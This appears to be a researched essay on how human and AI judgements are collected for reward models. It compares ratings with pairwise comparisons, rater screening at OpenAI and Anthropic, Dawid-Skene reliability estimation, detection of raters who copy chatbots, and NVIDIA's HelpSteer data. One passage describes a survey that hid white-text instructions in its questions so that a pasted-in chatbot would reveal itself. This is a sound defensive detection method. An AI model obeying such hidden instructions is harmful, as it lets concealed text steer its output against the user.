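*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and two co-authors, 2021) compared the formats on a task closer to a developer's problem. People watched short videos of an animated character that gestured while it spoke. The gestures came from a full model or from one of two versions of it that had less information about the speech. In one format, people chose the video with the more human-like movements or marked the two as equal. In the other, they rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited 130 people online and kept the 100 who passed hidden attention checks. Everyone judged the same ten pairs in both formats, and half began with comparisons.

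Comparisons were more reliable than ratings. The average of 12 people's judgements had a reliability of 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons, on a scale where 1 means the average contains no random variation between people. Individuals agreed far less. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.14 for ratings and 0.23 for comparisons.

By the usual formula for how reliability grows with the number of raters, raising the reliability of ratings from 0.62 to 0.77 would take about 25 people, while comparisons reached 0.77 with 12. People took 25 seconds to compare the two videos on a page and 31 seconds to rate them, so ratings would need about two and a half times as much paid time to match the comparisons. This estimate treats the two reliability figures as directly comparable, which they may not quite be, since one describes a video's rating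 and the other its record against another particular video. The six-second difference is also doubtful as a general result, because people could play both videos at once only when comparing.

Of the two weaker versions, the same one trailed the full model by more in both formats. The formats' rankings of individual videos were less similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.45, which means that roughly 72% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. A researcher who only wanted to know which model was better could have used either format.

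Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate text answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately had people compare pairs of the same answers. They then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. Over 500 pairs, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time, counting a tie as a third possible result. Chance alone would produce about 33%, so the kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.11.

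Most of the conflicts between the two formats involve ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. A rater can easily give two answers a 5 each and still prefer one when required to choose.

People using the same format also disagree often. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats is 63.1%. The figures come from different combinations of raters, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the format causes about as much disagreement as changing the person. The formats also conflicted most on pairs of similar quality, where raters disagreed with one another anyway.

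Some of the conflict may still arise because people value different things when rating answers than when comparing them. In one example, raters comparing two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while raters scoring the answers marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with dense answers doing better on ratings, so the direction of any such effect is unclear.

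The researchers then tested how each format affects a trained system. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they trained the reward models on judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 and 1.3 cents each. But nearly half of the comparisons were ties, which the training method discards, so a usable comparison cost about 2.4 cents, four times as much as a rating. Each reward model was used to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and people compared the selected answers with answers from a stronger model.

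| How people judged the final answers | Gain from the reward model trained on ratings | Gain from the reward model trained on comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By comparing them | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating them | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each gain is the increase in win rate over picking one of Alpaca's answers at random. In each test, the reward model trained on the format used for judging had the larger gain. A developer who trains on comparisons and also evaluates with them may therefore overestimate the benefit. Still, training on comparisons did better overall, at least when an AI did the labelling, because it was far ahead in one test and only slightly behind in the other.

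### What comparisons get wrong

Comparisons don't record how much better the winner is or whether it is good. Wolfert and Kucherenko point out that a poor system may win nearly every comparison against a very poor one. A developer who looks only at the wins could mistake the poor system for a good one. This matters when a company is deciding whether a model is ready to release or whether to keep paying for more data. These limitations are one reason to collect ratings, as NVIDIA did for its later datasets.

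Comparing every pair of systems also gets expensive as the number of systems grows. Three systems make three pairs, but ten make 45, while the number of ratings grows only in proportion to the number of systems. Wolfert and Kucherenko recommend ratings for testing more than three systems. A developer training a reward model is less affected, because it can leave most pairs out.

Comparisons can also form a cycle, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the reward model will score all three equally and predict even odds for each pair. Average ratings might also be equal, but the individual ratings would show that each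 answer had one rater who liked it and one who disliked it.

A single judge can also contradict itself in this way. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) looked for circles in the judgements of two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 on a public collection of chatbot answers. They found contradictions in 10.8% of cases for the smaller version and 7.6% for the larger.

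Their main concern was style. They took answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots, and had an AI judge choose between two answers to the same question. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct mistakes, and the judge evaluated the pair again. Across four AI judges and the three styles, the rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, but only about 9% of the time when it scored each separately from 1 to 7.

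Part of this gap arises because scores distinguish between answers less often than comparisons do. If a judge gives most pairs equal scores, its choice of winner will rarely change, whatever the reason for the change. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing the answers, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the instructions allowed ties.

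Scores could still detect real faults. The researchers also paired an answer that followed all its formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without any change in style, both formats usually identified the better answer, especially when the other had broken more instructions. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, mostly where it had broken only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. Making the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive also moved those chatbots well up a ranking based on comparisons, but had less effect on one based on scores.

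This is a good reason for developers that use AI feedback to try scores. It is much weaker evidence about human raters, because every judge was a language model, and AI judges don't have the faults that made OpenAI abandon ratings. Using a single model whose weights don't change avoids the differences in strictness between human raters. The model's standards also don't drift as outputs improve over a month, because it can score each answer without having seen the previous ones. The experiment therefore tested comparisons, with their usual weaknesses, against unusually consistent scores.

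People may also respond to style differently. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people favoured assertive answers, but they did not test whether comparing answers makes this preference stronger than scoring them does. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, the winning answers were on average no longer than the losing ones and used no more distinct words, but the answers were short, which left little room for padding. Repeating the MT-Bench rewrites with paid raters in both formats would directly test whether the format changes how much style influences people.

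### Ratings first, then comparisons among the leaders

A buyer can use both formats in the same job. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) examines how to find the best few items in a large pool with a limited budget for human judgements. It combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the simplest kind, with pairwise comparisons.

Comparisons are inefficient at the start. Forty answers make 780 possible pairs, and most of them include no contender for the top two places. Comparing the two worst answers gives almost no information about which are best. A few quick ratings can remove most of the weak answers, but comparisons are most useful for separating two strong answers that both get a thumbs-up, which ratings do badly.

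After each judgement, Goldberger and Rudi's method updates its estimate of every item's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then chooses the rating or comparison that should most reduce serious mistakes around the cut-off, per unit of money spent. Near the end of the budget, it switches to a rule based only on whether the next judgement would improve the final selection. The method begins mostly with ratings, though no rule requires this. In simulations with 40 items and two places to fill, it spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings and then gradually moved to comparisons of items near the cut-off.

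The benefit of using both formats depends on their relative price. The simulations assumed that a rating was right 75% of the time and a comparison 85%, and that the budget covered four ratings per item. Goldberger and Rudi measured how far the selected items fell short of the true best. With ratings alone, the shortfall was 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as with both formats. Comparisons alone did about as well as both when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. Raising the price of a comparison to three times that of a rating increased the shortfall by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with both.

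The gesture study suggests that the price of a comparison may often be too low for the mixture to help. Its participants took 25 seconds to compare two videos and 31 seconds to rate both, so one comparison took as long as about 1.6 ratings. However, a thumbs-up is probably quicker to give than a rating from 1 to 5, and long answers could raise the price of a comparison by making raters go back and forth between them.

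A developer could get much of the benefit without the algorithm. Goldberger and Rudi also tested a fixed plan that used the first half of the budget for ratings and the second half for comparisons, while their method still chose which items to judge. Letting the method choose the format as well did better in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%, but some of those gains were small.

All of these results come from simulated raters, and some depend on knowing in advance how accurate the raters are. When the simulated raters were right 85% and 90% of the time instead of the assumed 75% and 85%, the shortfall was 41% larger with 80 items, and 74% larger with 160, than if the method had been given the true figures. It assigned high confidence too early to items with several thumbs-up and started comparing them before collecting enough ratings of the others. Mixing strict and lenient raters did little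 harm. That is encouraging given OpenAI's experience, although a thumbs-up leaves raters much less room to apply their own scales than a score out of 10 does.

Picking the best few answers is also a narrower task than training a reward model. A developer could use the method to choose which of 40 drafts to keep as an example of good writing. But a reward model has to score bad answers as well as good ones, because the language model will produce both during training. If the developer used nearly all its comparisons on the top answers, the reward model would learn little about how to rank the rest.

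## How OpenAI checked its raters, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's raters had liked the 2019 summaries more than its researchers did. Ziegler and colleagues had dealt with those raters through Scale AI, sending it written instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons. For the next project, OpenAI worked much more closely with its raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe how they hired, taught and monitored raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of raters' time. This was before ChatGPT, when raters had no easy way to hand the work to a chatbot.

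### From recruitment to dismissal

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. A team that skips these steps doesn't know which cases its instructions need to settle.

OpenAI recruited raters through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. New raters first did a paid trial on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters stayed on if they met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers. The researchers used these gold questions to teach raters as well as test them. Scale's hidden questions in 2019 could help catch careless work, but even careful freelancers couldn't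 learn from them what they had misunderstood.

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. OpenAI gave raters no fixed rule for weighing these qualities against each other and told them they would learn how through practice and feedback. The instructions also included a table translating Reddit slang.

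Before reading the post and comparing two summaries of it, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. Someone who has read the post can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing them, so this order exposed ambiguities that a rater might otherwise have missed. The rater then recorded a choice on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was.

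The researchers kept checking raters' work after the trial. Other raters also answered between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions, which let the researchers calculate agreement rates and show raters the cases on which they differed. The researchers occasionally answered some of the same questions themselves. They also ran a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater by video call. They kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

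Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one unchanging model, to detect drift in raters' standards. Raters preferred the human-written summaries at about the same rate throughout, as expected if their standards hadn't changed.

On news articles, OpenAI's raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. A similar preference had looked like a lazy shortcut in 2019, so the researchers reviewed a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, the rater had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of the 20 human-written summaries in those judgements, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written the summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. The raters' explanations made sense, and the fault lay mostly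 in the summaries, which everyone had been treating as the standard.

### How much agreement a developer can demand

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often two people preferred the same summary, leaving out cases where either had no preference.

| Who | On which comparisons | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater and researcher | Weakest raters, hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Rater and researcher | Best raters, easiest pairs | about 85% |
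| Rater and researcher | Training data, on average | 73% |
| Two raters | Training data | 72% |
| Two researchers | Hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

The hardest pairs had two summaries from the same trained model, while the easiest had one from a weaker model and one written by a person.

The researchers' disagreements limit what a developer can ask of raters. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two equally good researchers make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

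agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 65% then means that each researcher is right about 77% of the time, and agreement of 80% means about 89%. A rater who never made a mistake would match a researcher only when the researcher was right, so they would agree on about 77% of the hardest pairs and 89% of the easiest. Both figures are lower if some pairs in each group are harder than others. A developer that required 90% agreement with one researcher's answers would therefore dismiss every rater, including one who made no mistakes.

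The 95% figure suggests that researchers could raise the limit by discussing the gold questions before settling the answers, because one may have noticed an invented detail that the other missed. But people also defer to confident colleagues, so 95% agreement after a discussion doesn't mean that 95% of the answers are right.

On the pairs that the researchers had judged most often, raters agreed with them 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Given the margins of error, it is safer to conclude that the raters applied the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers did, which was not the case in 2019.

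A rater's score depends on which pairs the rater was given, since 65% is a poor result on easy pairs but a good one on hard pairs. It also depends on luck. A rater whose true rate of agreement is 73% has about a one in ten chance of scoring 64% or less on a 50-question test. Among 40 such raters, about four would appear to fail despite being no worse than the rest. A 200-question test lowers that chance to less than one in 200, but it requires someone to settle the answers to many more questions.

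Having several people judge the same pair also helps. On pairs with enough overlapping judgements, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually bought one judgement per pair so they could cover more pairs.

The researchers also tried removing the less reliable data, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence judgements were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. Leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help either. The researchers took these results as a sign that the data was fairly good throughout.

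That seems reasonable. In their experiments, doubling the number of comparisons improved the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so discarding a fifth of the data should have lowered it by about a third of a point. Even a small rise in the average quality of the remaining data should have made up for that. The most likely explanation is that the weaker raters still on the project weren't much worse than the others, since the researchers had already dismissed the worst. This doesn't mean that a developer could skip the trial and the dismissals. The test also could not reveal mistakes that most of the raters shared, because it measured the reward model's accuracy against judgements from the same group.

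### Screening at OpenAI and a lighter approach at Anthropic

OpenAI tested raters on different abilities for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. The prompts covered far more than summaries, and some were sensitive, so the team wanted people who would notice harmful content. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale after a four-part test, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

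Candidates first flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared these flags with their own. Candidates then ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own too. Next, candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that together covered many groups but could not legally hire based on demographics.

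The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third, but they treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice by judgement. A strict 75% cut-off would have been demanding, since two of OpenAI's own researchers had agreed only 73% of the time on summaries, although that was a different task.

A careless rater could do more damage on this project than on the previous one. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the team split each ranking into every possible pair, which gave 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. One rushed ranking could therefore add up to 36 doubtful comparisons to the training data.

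The raters who passed the test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening, to see whether the model would please people who had not helped to train it. The second group agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures are no evidence that screening increased agreement, but the comparison was not a controlled test of the screening. OpenAI had also selected the first group for their sensitivity to harm, which might well make them disagree more.

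OpenAI also changed its instructions during the project, telling raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This changed the correct choice for any pair in which the more helpful answer was less truthful. A developer that changes its instructions therefore has to review its gold questions, or it will penalise raters who follow the new version.

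Anthropic did much less checking for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raters chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Anthropic invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held Amazon's "master" qualification, then looked closely only at the 20 or so most productive, who had supplied about 80% of the data. It judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because this was easier than testing their choices and the researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also choose well. It also hired workers through Upwork, with a similarly light check.

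The researchers measured their agreement with raters only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time on average, which the researchers called poor compared with OpenAI's results. They suspected that the sample was unusually hard. They had hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value for money as a smaller, intensively checked one.

The reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This can happen because training a model on thousands of judgements averages out individual mistakes. On a separate set of test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% that another team had reported for people.

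Averaging ratings doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. Anthropic had not expected its raters to check facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. The reward model's most confident errors on the test set were similar. In the worst one, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a polished answer with the wrong number of electors far above an honest "I don't know". The researchers pointed out that people had written this example and that the reward model had trained only on text from models, so the raters' habits may not be the whole explanation.

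### Estimating reliability without gold questions

A developer can estimate how accurate its raters are without knowing any of the right answers if several people judge the same items. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It works because accurate raters tend to agree with one another more often than inaccurate raters agree with anyone.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has one unknown right answer and that each rater has a fixed error rate for each possible right answer. For example, a rater who nearly always clicks the first option is almost always right when the first option is better and almost always wrong when the second is.

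The program starts with provisional answers, such as the majority choice on each item, and makes a first estimate of each rater's error rate by counting how often the rater disagrees with them. It then calculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the figures stop changing.

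Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same 1,000 pairs. For simplicity, each option is right half the time, and each rater is equally accurate whichever option is right.

| Result | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| All three agree | 440 |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 120 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 140 |
| Carla disagrees with the other two | 300 |

Ana agrees with the majority 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Carla 70%. Carla's figure is too high as a measure of how often she is right, because her own vote helped decide the majority. After enough rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla. These rates reproduce the table exactly. For example, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4, so the chance that they all agree is the sum, 0.44.

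The estimates change some of the answers. When Ana disagrees with both Ben and Carla, she loses a majority vote. But the chance that she is right and they are both wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072, while the chance that she is wrong and they are both right is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. Ana is therefore right in 60% of these cases.

The three raters would produce the same table if they were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, so the developer has to assume that raters mostly do better than chance. The method also needs more than one rater to judge the same items. OpenAI's shared pool of questions would have been suitable, but a dataset with one judgement per item has no agreement between raters to measure.

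The method fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Carla start copying their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 75% of the time. They now agree on every pair. Ana is still right 90% of the time, so she agrees with them on 70% of pairs. The accuracy estimates that best fit these results are 100% for Ben and Carla and 70% for Ana, so a developer who acted on them would dismiss the most accurate rater.

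It also fails when an item has no single right answer. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, a Reddit user is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her worries but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the situation. Four raters chose the first and three the second. If people who put accuracy first are in the minority across a whole dataset, the model will assign them high error rates and discount their judgements, even though they apply a sensible standard consistently. Researchers' answers can't always settle such cases. Stiennon and colleagues thought researchers' answers were a suitable standard for summaries, but they expected that when people disagree about how an AI model should behave, the task would need raters from the groups the model affects.

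### Raters who use AI tools

Ben and Carla's chatbot is a realistic worry. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier summarisation task on Mechanical Turk. They used keystroke records and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots are good at summarising, and the researchers warned that the rate might not carry over to other tasks.

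*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 of those had noticed answers produced by a language model. This figure probably understates how many researchers received such answers, since many may not have looked for them, and it doesn't measure how many workers used a language model. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed such answers. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

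The 44 mostly relied on impressions. Nearly two thirds mentioned a style that sounded like AI, and just as many mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five had used automated detectors, which are unreliable. When they suspected something, 57% excluded the answers, but 14% kept them without special treatment.

Most of the precautions they described are inexpensive. Of those who had taken any, about two thirds warned workers against using AI, 61% included attention checks and 32% disabled copying and pasting. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments on how well such measures work in surveys. Workers on Mechanical Turk were significantly more likely to use a language model than those on other platforms, and the choice of platform had more effect than telling people not to use one. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data. The experiments took place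 before AI agents that can operate a web browser were widely available, and disabling pasting won't stop these agents because they can type their answers.

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers included an invented AI tool, Nexis, in a list of tools that participants might have used. Anyone who claimed to have used it failed the attention check. The researchers also ended each written question with an instruction, in small white text, to mention Nexis in the answer. A person reading the screen wouldn't see it, but a chatbot would receive it if the person pasted in the whole question. The study also used a check from Prolific for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

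Researchers still review some answers themselves. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) used Prolific's automatic detection of AI-written text. Two participants each failed one of three attention checks, but the researchers read their answers, found them coherent and kept them.

These methods are mostly for written answers, but a rater comparing two outputs may leave only a click. Some checks from 2020 to 2022 have also become weaker. OpenAI read raters' explanations and Anthropic selected people who wrote well, but raters can now use a chatbot to do the writing in both cases. Anthropic's test might even favour raters who use one.

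*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs nothing from raters beyond their choices. The developer has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. On the questions where the model preferred the first output, a rater who copies a similar model will also answer "first" nearly every time, so they will agree with another rater about as often on two different questions as on the same one. Two honest raters will tend to agree on which of the model's answers were wrong, so they will agree more often on the same question than on different ones. A rater's score is their rate of agreement on the same question minus their rate on different questions, and it should be close to zero for a copier.

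The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured the probability that an honest rater would score higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average | Worst tenth of trials, at most |
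| --- | --- | --- |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Comparison with a model's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Dawid-Skene worked well when few raters copied GPT-4 but got much worse as their share approached 20%. In the worst trials, it ranked cheats above honest raters, as it did with Ben and Carla. Dawid-Skene often did better than the new method when all the cheats were of the other two kinds.

The new check works best when the developer happens to query the same model that the cheats are using. Some real raters scored lower than the average cheat, perhaps because they had hard questions or had cheated themselves. An honest rater whose answers match the model's will also score low, because the score measures only what a rater adds to the model's answers. It may be a sensible way to decide whose judgements are worth buying, but it is poor evidence that someone cheated.

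A developer that pays $2 for a human comparison overpays if the rater copies a chatbot's choice, even when the chatbot is fairly accurate, because the developer could have bought that choice directly for a cent or two. The developer also believes the copied judgements are independent human evidence, so it may use them to check a model that makes the same mistakes as the chatbot.

Some uses of AI may help raters judge better, though, such as asking a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term and then checking the answer. Some developers now cover AI use in their instructions to raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected comparisons to train reward models, included passages on using language models in its guideline for human raters. The researchers removed those passages before giving the guideline to AI judges.

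Higher pay may not solve the problem either. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms which rely on money and tighter control gradually destroy people's interest in the work and so encourage shortcuts. They cite an experiment in which preschool children who liked drawing drew less in their free time after receiving a promised reward. This is weak evidence about paid raters, who may have had little interest in repetitive comparisons to begin with. A simpler reason for doubt is that a developer who pays per judgement and triples the rate also triples what a rater earns by copying. The hourly wage that OpenAI paid in 2020 reduces this temptation, because raters earn nothing extra by rushing through comparisons.

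## NVIDIA's rating datasets and expert rubrics

OpenAI stopped using 1-to-10 ratings in 2019 because it couldn't easily tell careless raters from strict or generous ones. NVIDIA revived ratings in 2023 and tried to make them reliable with written definitions, several raters per answer and heavy filtering. Other developers have an expert list what a good answer must contain and then check each item separately, so nobody has to score the answer as a whole.

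### What NVIDIA's raters scored

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced the first of NVIDIA's datasets in *HelpSteer*. They argued that a comparison doesn't show why the rater preferred an answer. If raters often choose the longer answer, a reward model may learn to reward length. NVIDIA therefore asked raters to give each answer five separate scores from 0 to 4.

| Quality | What the rater judges |
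| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall |
| Correctness | Whether it gives the relevant facts without errors |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear and consistent |
| Complexity | How much expertise someone would need to write it |
| Verbosity | How much detail it goes into |

A verbosity score of 4 isn't better than a score of 2. Scoring length separately helps the reward model distinguish it from quality. In HelpSteer, helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.26 with verbosity, compared with 0.85 with correctness.

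Scale AI supplied about 200 raters in the United States, who took a training course and a test on 35 sample answers. The finished dataset has 37,120 rated answers. Only one person rated each answer, so the data can't show whether a second rater would have given the same scores.

For the next release, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it. Each rater scored two answers to the same prompt in succession. This gives ratings some of the benefit of comparisons, because a rater who thinks one answer is much better can show that in the scores.

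The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa that squares the size of each disagreement, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
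| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Agreement between raters on coherence is low partly because nearly all the answers were coherent. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for raters to agree about.

After the first ratings, NVIDIA and Scale clarified the instructions for awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. If an answer had more than three ratings, they kept the three closest to one another. Scale also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped samples whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart, about 10% of the total. In total, they and Scale discarded roughly half of all the ratings.

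### How much of the agreement comes from filtering

Clearer instructions can make raters more reliable, whereas deleting the ratings that disagree raises kappa without doing so. Suppose five people rate an answer 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. Keeping the closest three ratings leaves 3, 4 and 4, and the average rises from 2.4 to 3.7. If the two low raters had noticed a factual error that the others missed, the filter discards the most useful judgements.

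Keeping only the closest three of five ratings for each answer can raise kappa greatly. Five people who picked numbers from 0 to 4 at random would reach a weighted kappa of roughly 0.8 this way. A two-point limit on the spread of those three ratings wouldn't exclude any answers, because any five ratings on this scale include three within two points of one another.

HelpSteer2's raters agreed much more than chance would predict, with an initial kappa of 0.465. Most answers had only three raters. The average was 3.41, so if every answer had either three or five, about one in five had five. Some of the rise in kappa to 0.791 probably came from the better instructions, but we can't tell how much from these figures. The final kappa comes from filtered judgements, so it shouldn't be compared with kappas from unfiltered ones, such as those from OpenAI's early projects.

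A better test is whether the data trains a good reward model. NVIDIA tested this with RewardBench, a set of 2,985 items that each contain a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better answer the higher score. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had far more rated answers. The extra raters can't be credited with the whole difference, because HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and most of its answers came from stronger models.

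### The same answers, rated and compared

After scoring both answers to a prompt, HelpSteer2's raters also chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but couldn't call a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used these judgements to compare scores with preferences on the same prompts and answers.

The researchers again kept the three closest judgements for each pair and averaged them. They discarded 10% of the pairs because those three still disagreed too much, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. Filtering left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. The unfiltered figure is close to the 0.465 for the first helpfulness ratings, so the same pool of raters doesn't seem to have been much more reliable when comparing answers.

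NVIDIA's ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. The two formats often disagreed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but there the ratings and comparisons were separate jobs. NVIDIA's raters did both in one sitting, so they were unlikely to prefer an answer they had just scored much lower. The comparisons still added some detail, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

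A reward model trained on ratings learns to predict the raters' score. If the raters' average is 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the penalty is the squared error, 0.8² = 0.64. A reward model trained on comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry formula, and NVIDIA tried three versions of its penalty. In these formulas, d is the model's score for the winning response minus its score for the losing one, m is the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the predicted chance that raters prefer the winning response.

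- Winner only: −log σ(d)
- Strength as a margin: −log σ(d − m)
- Strength as a weight: −m × log σ(d)

If raters called the winner much better (m = 3) and the model puts it ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31 in the standard version, 2.13 in the margin version and 0.94 in the weighted version. The margin version heavily penalizes leads well below 3, while the weighted version counts a strong preference three times.

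All the reward models started from the same version of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

These results don't support the claim that comparisons are better in general. The best model trained on ratings beat the best one trained only on comparisons by 0.3 points, or about nine test items if all items counted equally, which is too small a gap to show which is better. Training on the usual kind of comparison, which records only the winner, gave slightly worse results. If anything, the test should have favoured comparisons, because RewardBench is itself a test of picking the better of two answers, and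 Bansal and colleagues found that reward models gain more when people judge the results in the format used for training.

A developer who already has ratings can't simply convert them into comparisons. When NVIDIA tried this by treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one, the resulting data trained weaker reward models. Using both ratings and comparisons collected directly from raters produced the best result, but it required more work from them.

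WebGPT merged "much better" with "better" because the distinction didn't help its reward model. In NVIDIA's test, weighting each comparison by how strongly the rater preferred the winner added 1.2 points. The raters' written explanations were less useful. A model that learned to write an explanation before naming the winner scored 88.1, while one that learned only to name the winner scored 90.0.

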